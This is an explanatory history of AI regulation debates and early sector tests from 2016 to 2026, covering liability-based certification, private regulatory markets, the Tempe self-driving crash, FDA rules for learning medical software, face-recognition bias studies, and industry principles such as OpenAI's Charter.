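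Ducey thought the state knew too little to write good rules, and Musk thought it would learn too late. Musk's proposal that the government begin by gaining "insight" into current research, reported by NPR (2017), partly answers Ducey's concern, because an agency can observe research without knowing what the right rules are. But it would need a legal right to inspect companies' work, and in 2016 the White House had only asked companies to report their progress voluntarily. Musk also did not say what the agency would have to observe before ordering a pause. To lift a pause, it would need a way to tell that a system was safe, and in 2017 researchers had no such test for very capable systems.

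### Regulating uses and leaving research alone

A panel of 17 experts had taken nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report published in September 2016 by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel thought it would be a mistake to regulate AI in general, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly from one field to another. It saw no imminent threat to humankind and was more afraid that public alarm would lead to rules that stifled useful technology or drove it abroad.

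The panel still wanted governments to act. It asked for technical expertise at every level of government, more money for research on AI's social effects, and fewer legal obstacles for outsiders who examine AI systems. It also drew on studies of privacy law, which had found that companies developed serious internal checks when the law set broad goals and officials enforced them firmly, while detailed rules tended to produce superficial compliance.

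Oren Etzioni, a member of the panel, ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. He responded to Musk within days, in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. He opposed a new regulatory body and asked instead for better public information and for research on "AI guardians", meaning AI systems that monitor other AI systems. In September 2017 he proposed three rules of his own in the *New York Times*:

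- An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator, so nobody can escape blame by saying that the machine did it.
- It must make clear that it is not human.
- It may not keep or pass on confidential information without permission from the source.

In December 2018, Etzioni proposed what he called a middle way in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. He wanted governments to leave AI research alone and regulate applications in fields such as transport and medicine. He thought regulation was too slow and blunt for a fast-moving science and could easily be distorted by political pressure. He had also warned that countries such as China would not slow down if America did. Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer replied in the same issue that even his proposal went too far and that governments should allow new uses of AI by default.

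Etzioni's approach handles the timing problem well when failures are visible and limited, because legislators do not have to predict what AI will do in general. A road safety agency, for example, can wait until there is a car to inspect, and it already has expertise in cars. His disclosure rule did not require a forecast either, and California passed a narrow version of it in 2018, covering bots that try to sell things or influence votes.

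But this approach assumes that harm starts with an application. If a system could do serious damage while its developers were still testing it, the damage would occur during research, which Etzioni wanted to leave unregulated. The line between research and application is also hard to draw, because a laboratory can publish a trained model as research and other people can build products on it the same week. Musk and Etzioni disagreed mainly about facts, namely how capable AI would become and whether people could recover from its worst failures. Someone who shared Musk's expectations could not accept an exemption for research, while a general pause would seem to have little point if Etzioni was right.

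### Scherer's certificate

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the American lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a middle course between a ban and no regulation. He doubted that public money for safety research would have much effect by itself, because companies would far outspend the government and would still need a reason to use the results. He wanted to give them that reason through tort law, which decides when someone who causes harm must pay the victim.

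Congress would pass an Artificial Intelligence Development Act and create an agency with a policymaking board and a staff of certifiers. The agency could not ban an AI system for being unsafe. It would offer developers a certificate that gave them better terms in court. A developer who wanted one would go through these steps:

1. It tests the system in closed conditions that the agency has laid down. The agency might forbid tests on networked computers, on robots that can handle objects, or on systems above a certain level of computing power. The Act's strict liability would not apply to these tests.
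2. It applies for a certificate and hands over the complete source code, a description of the test environments, the results, and anything else that bears on safety.
3. The agency runs its own tests and compares the system with published standards, such as the risk of physical harm, whether its goals match human interests, and whether people can keep control of it.
4. If the system passes, the agency certifies it, perhaps only for certain settings. New versions get a faster review.
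5. The developer sells the system under a licence that forbids distributors to modify it.

After that, the certificate matters only if the system hurts someone. A victim of a certified system has to prove negligence, meaning that someone was careless in designing, making or operating it. Sellers and makers of an uncertified system face strict liability, so they must pay even if they were careful. Their liability is also joint and several, so the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them.

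Suppose a warehouse robot reverses into a worker and causes $2 million in damages. If the robot has no certificate, the worker only has to show that it caused her injury. She can claim the full amount from the distributor, for instance, even if the developer's software was at fault. The distributor then has to sue the developer to recover the money, and bears the loss if the developer is bankrupt. Distributors who know this will examine uncertified robots carefully or refuse to stock them.

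If the agency has certified the same robot, the worker has to find out how the developer tested it and persuade a court that the testing was careless. If she succeeds, she gets the $2 million, and the agency has to publish a report on what went wrong, much as investigators do after a plane crash. If she wins but all the companies involved are insolvent, a public fund pays her. If she can't prove negligence, she gets nothing, because the fund only covers people who have won their case.

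Suppose the companies expect a 10% chance of one such accident over the product's life. Without a certificate, their expected bill is $200,000. If victims could prove negligence in three cases out of ten, a certificate would cut the bill to $60,000, so the companies will apply if the tests and paperwork cost less than the $140,000 saved. If they don't apply, they still have a reason to make the robot safer, since they pay for every accident.

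The developer's certificate doesn't protect a dishonest or careless distributor. If the distributor alters the software, a court decides before the trial at what point the robot stopped matching the certified version. Companies responsible for the product before that point keep their limited liability, and those responsible after it face strict liability.

This design requires less government foresight than most. The strict liability rule works before anyone in government knows which accidents to expect, because it leaves companies to anticipate them. Certified companies, however, have less money at stake than uncertified ones, so they gain less from exceeding the agency's standard. If that standard is poor, certification protects companies whose products are dangerous.

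Very large disasters are a more serious problem. A company with $50 million cannot pay for $10 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit covers only 0.5% of the harm. Scherer acknowledged that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, governments might need something like the American system for new drugs, which cannot be sold until officials approve them. He also mentioned compulsory insurance, which would let insurers put a price on the risk. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) relies on strict liability for these cases, making developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, pay for catastrophic harm even if the victims cannot prove negligence or a defect. The institute also objected that developers use contracts to pass liability on to smaller companies that have little ability to test the models.

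### Three objections to an AI agency

An agency that regulates AI needs a definition of it. Scherer noted that the leading textbook gives eight, based on thinking or acting either like a human or rationally. The meaning also shifts, since people tend to stop calling a task intelligent once computers can do it. Scherer proposed that the agency write the definition, revise it periodically, and ask Congress to ratify each change, because the definition also sets the limits of the agency's power. Any definition would cover too much or too little, but he pointed out that courts and legislatures accept this in other fields. The AI100 panel gave more weight to the difficulty of defining AI and preferred to regulate by field, partly because a law on cars, for example, does not have to define intelligence.

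A harder objection was that agencies might lack the expertise to regulate AI. When a technology is young, the people building it may be the only ones who can judge its risks, and companies can pay them far more than an agency can. The field had also changed direction several times, so experts on the AI of 2016 might be poor judges of what came next. American agencies write rules slowly, which makes the timing problem worse. Scherer still trusted an agency more than a jury, which often hears only from experts chosen and paid by the two sides.

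The last objection was that regulators might not be able to find the work. A person can write AI software on a laptop at home, which is much easier to hide than a nuclear plant. Scherer called such research discreet, because it needs little visible equipment, and diffuse, because the people involved may live in different countries and never meet. His example was scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. On one day in April 2015, nine people made 19 changes to it. Two listed addresses in Switzerland, two in France, one in the United States and one in India, and the rest gave no location. A company that disliked its country's rules could also move its AI work abroad fairly cheaply.

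Scherer replied that the most important systems would probably come from large, visible companies. Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind in 2014, and he thought big organisations would have an even greater advantage if computing power turned out to be crucial. Computing power did turn out to be crucial, and companies with enormous computing budgets built the leading systems of the following decade. Regulators therefore know where most of the leading models come from. His worry about diffuse development still applies when a company lets anyone download a trained model, since people anywhere can then modify it.

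### Calo on expertise and public purchasing

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had hosted the first White House workshop on AI and sat on the AI100 panel. Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, set out questions for officials and mostly left the answers to them. He found no congressional hearing on AI before 2016.

He disagreed with the common view that law is always too slow for technology. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 aged badly because Congress based it on assumptions about the electronic communication of its day. The Federal Trade Commission, however, enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive practices that hardly depends on the technology a company uses, and it has kept applying that ban to new products. Such a ban eases the timing problem for familiar harms, such as cheating customers, but it helps less when nobody has yet agreed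 on what a company should do, for instance how much testing a very capable system needs.

Calo thought a lack of expertise better explained weak regulation. An agency without its own experts has to either take the word of companies with an interest in the outcome or do nothing. The remedies he listed included an advisory committee on AI, a separate federal robotics commission, and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science until 1995. He also thought each branch of government could hire technical staff and test companies' claims in its own laboratories.

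He thought governments underused public purchasing as a policy tool. A government can require privacy, security and other safeguards in its contracts for AI. If enough companies want those contracts, the whole market may adopt the same practices. This requires no new statute and no general definition of AI, and officials can change the terms with the next contract. But it only works on companies that want to sell to the government, and it depends on expertise as much as regulation does, because a badly informed buyer will write bad contract terms.

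Calo also wanted to make it easier for outsiders to check companies' claims. Laws on trade secrets, computer misuse and copy protection could discourage researchers from examining a proprietary system, and several groups of experts had asked for changes. He did not regard ethical codes as a replacement for public policy, because a company can drop its code without penalty.

Calo had little patience for Musk's fears. He did not expect AI to threaten humanity's existence in the foreseeable future, and he worried that talk of an apocalypse took attention and money away from present harms such as biased decisions. He accepted that a remote but terrible danger deserves some thought, so he objected mostly to the amount of attention it received. His objection rested partly on the claim that no existing method pointed towards broad, humanlike intelligence. That claim became much harder to defend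 when general-purpose language models appeared within a few years.

### Private regulators competing for clients

Jack Clark, then head of policy at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Toronto who also advised OpenAI, accepted that governments would struggle to hire enough experts. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), finished in late 2019, they proposed that AI companies pay for the expertise and that private organisations compete to regulate them under government supervision.

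The government first decides what result it wants. It then licenses private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, and requires every AI company to choose one and buy its services. Each regulator works out its own methods. The government mostly supervises the regulators and leaves the daily oversight of companies to them.

Clark and Hadfield used commercial drones as their example, because an attacker can fool a drone's AI with doctored images or other misleading inputs. If the government allowed such attacks to cause no more than one crash per million flights, one private regulator might test each drone's software before sale, while another might monitor the drones in flight and ground any that behaved oddly. Drone companies would prefer whichever method was cheaper and less of a nuisance. Officials would not have to understand either method fully, since they could compare the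 crash records of the two regulators' clients.

This differs from self-governance because elected governments, not companies, choose the result. Clark and Hadfield thought that governments, short of staff, were already handing decisions to companies. European law, for example, gave people a right to have some search results about them removed, but Google had to decide the individual cases. In 2016 its internal panels were handling nearly 600 claims a day.

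The obvious danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A private regulator needs clients, and leniency may be the easiest way to attract them. Clark and Hadfield discussed two bad precedents. Credit rating agencies, paid by the issuers of the securities they rated, gave high ratings to the mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008. American aviation officials let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

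They replied that governments can design the market to make capture and collusion less likely. A private regulator has to be independent of the companies it oversees, unlike Boeing's staff. It also needs a licence, and the government checks whether its clients achieve the required results. A lax regulator may win clients for a while, but it risks losing its whole business if those clients' drones keep crashing. They found more encouraging examples in private certification of medical devices and in British legal services, where a public board supervises the bodies that regulate lawyers.

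The reply is convincing for drones, because crashes are frequent enough to count and small enough to learn from. It is much weaker for a disaster that might happen only once. A private regulator with poor methods could have a spotless record until the disaster, and revoking its licence afterwards would achieve little. For such risks, officials would have to judge the regulator's methods directly, which requires the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

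Hadfield and Clark made the proposal again in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), after Clark had helped to found Anthropic. A later California bill, SB 813, combined private regulators with a legal reward much like Scherer's. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and developers of certified systems would gain a defence against some lawsuits. Andrew Freedman, a supporter of this kind of voluntary certification, told MeriTalk that it would help a developer show it had met a standard of care. He also thought private certifiers could avoid the delay that leaves standards out of date by the time Congress passes them.

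### Advice for a world with superintelligent AI

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, all then at Oxford, considered AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, a case none of these designs specifically addressed. They thought it was too early to recommend particular laws. Instead, they asked which direction policy should move in from wherever it was, looking for directions that people with different values could all support. They compared this approach to a vector field, a mathematical map with an arrow at every point.

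Some of their recommendations were familiar, such as more work on safety and steady technical progress. Others followed from the unusually high stakes. If AI made the world vastly richer, a small share of the gains could make everyone well off, so they thought it should be easier than usual to agree to share the gains widely. They also wanted protection for digital minds, in case some AI systems could suffer.

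An especially demanding proposal for governments was conditional stabilisation. If AI turned out to let small groups cause enormous destruction, the world might need very strong surveillance or central control to survive. Under the proposal, governments would have the ability to impose such measures but would use it only if necessary. This would let them wait for evidence and still act in time, but they might also use that ability when there was no emergency.

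They wanted decision-makers to be quick, adaptable and technically competent, and willing to reason from first principles when precedents failed. Few public bodies of the 2010s were like that. American agencies, for example, had to analyse a proposed rule, get it cleared and take public comments before it took effect. The advice was too general to put into a bill, but it does help in comparing bills. Scherer's agency had the sort of speed they wanted, because it could update its testing rules at once and consult afterwards.

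### A British list and its author's second thoughts

In 2019 a British policy professional drew up a more practical list by borrowing from nuclear safety. The author published the work, *A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*, only in 2022, adding notes on what had changed since 2019. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that could rapidly and radically change human welfare or power.

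Britain's register of national risks covered only dangers with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring within five years. A danger that most experts placed decades away would not appear on it, so no minister would have to prepare for it. One author wanted assessments of catastrophic risks to look at least 20 years ahead, which would make officials start preparing earlier without requiring them to regulate anything yet.

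Several of the other proposals no longer appealed to their author three years later:

| Proposal in 2019 | The author's view in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Pay for AI safety research | Less keen, because government money for AI might also make systems more capable. Any grants would need careful restrictions. |
| Record AI incidents and share the information between laboratories | Nice to have, but not a priority. |
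| Protect leading laboratories, for example with security clearances for DeepMind staff | No strong view, but probably excessive for now and might intensify a race. |
| Officially recognise extreme risks from AI | Not necessary. Rules for present harms should leave room to deal with extreme ones later. |
| Prepare emergency defences, such as manual shut-offs for the internet or electricity | Too early to do much, apart from general work on helping society recover from disasters. |
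| Set up an independent regulator | Still strongly in favour. |

The author's change of mind about research funding is the most surprising, since almost everyone had agreed on it in 2016. The author had calculated that 0.1% of Britain's £3 billion research budget, or £3 million, could pay for all the technical work on AI safety then under way worldwide. That estimate looks too low compared with private grants at the time, but the sum was certainly small for a government. By 2022 the author was concerned that a safety grant can help a company build a stronger product, because a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The author would still have supported work on governance and ethics, and perhaps on technical safety.

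The author's doubts about protecting laboratories resemble Dafoe's warning about secrecy. Guards and clearances make it harder for a rival to steal a model, but they also show other governments that the model is worth stealing.

The author still supported creating a regulator because it could be useful before anyone knew exactly what to regulate. The model was Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which gets 97% of its money from fees on the sites it oversees. Its inspectors set goals and leave operators to show how they will meet them, and a quiet conversation is enough to fix a problem about nine times out of ten. A similar AI regulator would inspect random samples of projects and code, and require advance permission only for the riskiest steps.

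Such a body would spend most of its time on ordinary matters, which the author saw as an advantage. Nuclear inspectors also check routine health and safety, and a site that is careless about small things is more likely to have a serious accident. Inspectors who visited AI companies regularly would learn which ones cut corners, and in an emergency they could "pull the plug". To do this they would need legal powers from the start, including the right to enter a site and seize evidence, even if they rarely used them.

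## Self-driving cars, medical software and face recognition as early tests of regulation

While scholars were proposing new AI regulators, American officials already had to deal with AI in cars, hospitals and police departments. The White House had said in 2016 that existing agencies should handle AI in their own fields, and these three uses were the first real tests of that approach. In each case, what officials did depended heavily on the powers they already had.

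### Who regulates a car that drives itself

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls. The states license drivers, write traffic laws and set insurance rules. A state may not set a different standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers. This division works well when the driver is a person. A self-driving system is part of the vehicle but also does the driver's job, so each level of government can claim authority over it or leave it to the other.

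Federal standards covered equipment such as mirrors, seat belts and steering columns, but not whether software could recognise a cyclist. So a company could fit self-driving equipment to an ordinary car and test it on public roads without NHTSA's permission. It needed an exemption only to sell cars that lacked something the standards required, such as a brake pedal, and the exemption covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

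Federal officials issued four guidance documents between 2016 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). The September 2017 document listed 12 safety subjects and invited companies to publish an assessment of their own work on each. The assessments were voluntary, and NHTSA did not approve or grade them. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted an assessment, while 62 held the permits California required for testing. By March 2026 the number of assessments had reached only 33.

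### The bills of 2017

The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote on 6 September 2017, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, that autumn. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Section-by-Section Comparison of House and Senate Autonomous Vehicle Bills* (2017) shows how much they had in common:

| | SELF DRIVE Act | AV START Act |
|---|---|---|
| State rules on design, construction and performance | Forbidden if they restrict these unreasonably, even through licensing or registration | Forbidden on any subject that the safety reports cover |
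| Exempt vehicles per manufacturer | 25,000 in the first year, rising to 100,000 | 15,000 in the first year, rising to 80,000 |
| Safety reports | Compulsory, but officials need not publish them | Compulsory, and public within 60 days |
| Can officials hold back a car until they have reviewed its report? | No | No |

The bill would have required companies to describe their safety work. In return, they would have been protected from state rules and allowed up to 40 times as many exempt vehicles. Supporters argued that nobody can design a car for fifty different sets of rules. But states would have lost their power over these vehicles at once, while federal standards for self-driving systems would have taken years to write. Associations of governors, state legislatures and motor vehicle administrators sent two joint letters while the bill was in the House, according to NCSL's *House Passes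 Autonomous Vehicle Bill Expanding Federal Pre-emption* (2017).

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The early account that Zwetsloot and Dafoe relied on, in which the car detected her in time but engineers had turned off its emergency braking, was incomplete. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

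- **5.6 seconds before impact:** Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 2.7 seconds:** The software switches back and forth between "vehicle" and "other", its label for an unknown object.
- **2.6 seconds:** It decides she is a bicycle, travelling along the next lane.
- **1.5 seconds:** She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her.
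- **1.2 seconds:** She is a bicycle directly ahead, and it is too late to steer. The software holds off braking for one second.
- **0.2 seconds:** It sounds an alert and starts to slow down gently.

The car hit her at 39 mph. Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary.

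Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it relied on the operator to respond. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's permitted maximum from the moment it recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph, if the brakes had taken full effect at once. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving. No federal standard required either feature.

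The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The company had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in the field. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

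Uber stopped its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. In a simulation of the crash, its revised software detected the woman 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time.

The wider response was small. Arizona kept its rules, so other companies could still test there as Uber had. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018, and its officials told the investigators that the crash had heavily influenced that guidance. Permits there were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and the state sent every application back for more information. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety assessments and evaluate them, but the assessments were still voluntary in 2026.

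### Why Congress passed nothing

The crash made senators more wary of the AV START Act, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. But Dianne Feinstein of California, whose state had regulated the testing of self-driving cars since 2014, had already said in December 2017 that she strongly opposed the bill. She and four other Democratic senators then kept it off the Senate floor. They objected that it would override state law, offered weak protection against hacking, and set no deadlines for new federal standards, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*.

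Trial lawyers feared that companies would force crash victims into private arbitration. The sponsors offered changes, and the lawyers' association at first supported one that preserved claims under state law. It withdrew its support after reading the whole bill, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Letter to Senate on AV START Act* (2018), safety campaigners cited the 37,133 people killed on American roads in 2017 and asked senators to pass a different law, one requiring proven safety technology in all new cars.

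In December 2018 the sponsors hoped to attach the bill to a spending measure, but Congress was fighting over Donald Trump's border wall. John Thune, the bill's main sponsor, said, "You can put a nail in that coffin" (quoted in Dodge, 2018, *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now*).

The fatal accident did not lead to a federal law. The bill before Congress at the time was largely what the industry wanted, so the accident helped the bill's opponents, who had enough votes to block it but not to pass a stricter one. Meanwhile, companies could keep testing under state law, so they had little reason to accept tougher terms.

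### Cars from 2021 to 2026

NHTSA eventually acted under its existing powers. Under an order issued in 2021, companies must report a crash if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers driver-assistance features as well as fully self-driving cars. The agency amended it three times, and in 2025 it extended some deadlines and changed which incidents companies must report.

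Standards took much longer. By March 2026, NHTSA had finished one of the eleven rules on automated vehicles it had worked on since 2018. That rule adapted crash-protection standards to cars without a driver's seat or controls. By then, 43 states had passed their own laws, and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, was selling driverless rides in several cities.

In 2026 a new version of the SELF DRIVE Act proposed to override state bans on self-driving cars if the manufacturer had prepared a safety case. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* said the bill was unlikely to pass in that session of Congress. On 30 July NHTSA allowed the robotaxi maker Zoox to operate 2,500 vehicles that do not meet the usual standards. The agency was also planning its first requirements for how driverless cars must behave on the road, and tests to measure that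 behavior, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Waymo had recently recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed. Others had failed to stop for school buses. If NHTSA meets its target, the rules will come about a decade after the Tempe crash.

### Medical software that keeps learning

Unlike NHTSA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require companies to get its permission before they sell a product, and it generally does so for software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. In December 2016, Congress exempted wellness apps and some programs that advise doctors and let them check the reasoning independently. Since doctors usually can't check the reasoning of a deep-learning system, much of the new AI still needed FDA permission.

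In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. Its developer had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics. It correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without.

Those figures describe one version of the program. Most of the AI that the FDA had authorised so far was "locked", meaning that it gave the same answer to the same input until its maker released an update. If a program keeps learning from new patients, nobody has tested the version that will be in use next year, and it may have become worse for some groups while improving on average. If the FDA had required a new application for every significant change, a company that retrained its software each month would have spent most of its time waiting for permission, or left known errors uncorrected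 to avoid the paperwork.

In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed approving future changes to medical software in advance. With its first application, a developer would submit one document listing the changes it expected to make and another explaining how it would make them, including the data for retraining, the tests an update had to pass, and what would happen if it failed. The developer could then release any update that stayed within the plan and keep a record of it.

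One of the FDA's examples was a program that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. If the agreed plan is to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies, an update that does this needs no further review. If the developer also wants to claim that the program can predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead, the FDA has to examine the new claim first.

The plan depends on the quality of its tests. If a developer checks dozens of updates against the same set of patients, the software may end up working well only for those patients. The FDA therefore also wanted companies to monitor how their products performed in actual use.

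The agency tried the idea soon afterwards, in February 2020, when it authorised a program that guides nurses through heart scans, along with a plan for future changes. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance two years later. Developers have mostly used the plans for updates that they train and test before release, and software that keeps learning by itself in a hospital remains rare.

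The FDA did all this without a famous disaster to prompt it, but its oversight had limits. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the FDA had never reviewed it. When Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the program at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021, they found it had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

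### Face recognition and unequal errors

No agency had to approve face recognition before the police used it. The pressure for rules came from researchers and civil liberties groups.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The standard test collections consisted mostly of light-skinned people, so they assembled their own from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces by skin type on a scale from dermatology. No program was wrong more than 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women Microsoft's was wrong 20.8% of the time, Face++'s 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%.

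Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested all three companies' software again in a study published in 2019 and found much lower error rates. Microsoft's rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%. The study also tested software from Amazon, which was selling it to police and had not been covered in the first study, and found an error rate of 31% for the same group. Amazon correctly objected that guessing a person's sex is a different task from identifying a suspect. A high error rate on the first task suggests a problem with the second but does not show how large it is.

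In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory with no power to regulate, measured identification directly by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of 8 million people. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. At the upper end, a program that makes one false match in 100,000 comparisons of white faces would make one in 1,000 comparisons of Asian or African American faces. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference when searching a database, so buyers who checked the results could avoid the worst of the problem.

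On 14 May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to forbid city departments, including the police, to use face recognition. The ban did not apply to businesses, private individuals or federal agencies at the airport. The board had to amend the law that December because its wording had unintentionally ruled out city employees' iPhones, which unlocked by recognising a face.

San Francisco's supervisors objected to face recognition because it made errors and because it could be used to track people wherever they went. Better engineering could correct the errors Buolamwini and Gebru found, but it would also make tracking more effective. Somerville, Oakland and Boston passed bans similar to San Francisco's within about a year.

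### Microsoft asks for a law

In July 2018, during employee protests over government contracts at several technology companies, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to regulate face recognition. That December he proposed a law that would require companies to let outsiders test their software for bias, shops to post notices when they used face recognition, and people to review important decisions. Police would usually need a court order to use the technology to follow a particular person. Smith warned of a "race to the bottom" between companies, much as Musk had in his speech to the governors.

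Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the kind of law it got. In its home state of Washington, it supported a bill sponsored by Joe Nguyen, who worked for the company. The bill passed in March 2020 and lets public agencies use face recognition if they publish a report, allow independent testing and train their staff. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union had wanted a moratorium instead. The law contained real safeguards, but it also let companies keep selling face recognition to public agencies, which San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using.

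Congress held hearings on face recognition in 2019 but passed no general law. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition business, Amazon suspended sales to the police for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to them until there was a national law. That same month the public learned that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false match. He sued, and Detroit tightened its rules in a 2024 settlement.

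### What prompted governments to act

The Tempe crash was the most visible accident in any of these fields, but it led to little new law. It did prompt action by officials who didn't need a new law, such as Arizona's governor and Pennsylvania's transport officials. Similarly, in October 2023 a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's permits three weeks later.

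Whether a regulator existed was a better predictor, but its powers mattered more. NHTSA regulated cars, but it mostly steps in after a product is on the road. Medical companies needed the FDA's permission to sell, which gave them a reason to help design a workable system and let the agency see the problem before their products reached patients.

Organised local opposition best predicted outright bans. It succeeded where a government was restricting its own departments, because this took only a majority on a city board and no technical staff. Such bans are also easy to undo. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022, after violent crime rose.

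These are a few cases from one country, and they differ in many ways besides the ones compared here. They still fit the timing problem, because the bodies that acted early were the ones that did not have to wait for Congress.

General-purpose AI had no regulator of its own in 2019. A city could stop its police from buying a product but could not control how a laboratory elsewhere trained it. The FDA's method also depends on a stated purpose and a measure of success. A developer can promise that an alarm will keep detecting 95% of emergencies, but no single figure can measure how well a system writes software, answers medical questions and drafts letters.

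Compulsory incident reporting is easier to transfer to other AI systems, since officials can collect reports before they know what a safe system looks like. They would still have to decide what counts as an incident. A car crash is obvious, and the investigators in Tempe had sensor records accurate to a fraction of a second and worked for an agency with fifty years of practice in reading such records. When a chatbot gives someone bad advice, the harm may happen weeks later, and the company may hold the only record of the conversation.

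## Company self-governance and its critics, 2016 to 2019

No regulator oversaw general-purpose AI, so companies and researchers wrote most of the rules for building it. They founded a joint nonprofit, signed statements of principle, set up review committees and, in one case, delayed the release of a model. Some of these steps changed what a company sold. But outsiders could not enforce them, and companies could change the rules they had written.

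### The Partnership on AI, Asilomar and OpenAI's Charter

In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that would study the effects of AI and recommend good practice. Apple joined a few months later, followed by dozens of universities, charities and campaign groups. Members agreed to a short list of tenets, such as keeping AI research socially responsible. The Partnership could publish advice, but it did not inspect members' products or punish members who ignored the advice. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change the attitude of member companies.

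In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers and executives to Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. They adopted 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. One was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, but signing did not commit them to any specific action. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) admitted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that such commitments were abstract, but thought them useful because developers are more likely to cooperate when they know that their rivals share a concern.

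OpenAI made a more specific promise in its Charter of April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with too little time for precautions, so if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

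This promise dealt directly with racing, which few other company promises did. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival shared its values, how close the rival was and what help to give. In 2023 OpenAI still cited the clause as one of the arrangements that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 did not mention stepping aside. OpenAI now expected to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The Charter, including the clause, was still on its website that June, so it is unclear whether the promise stands.

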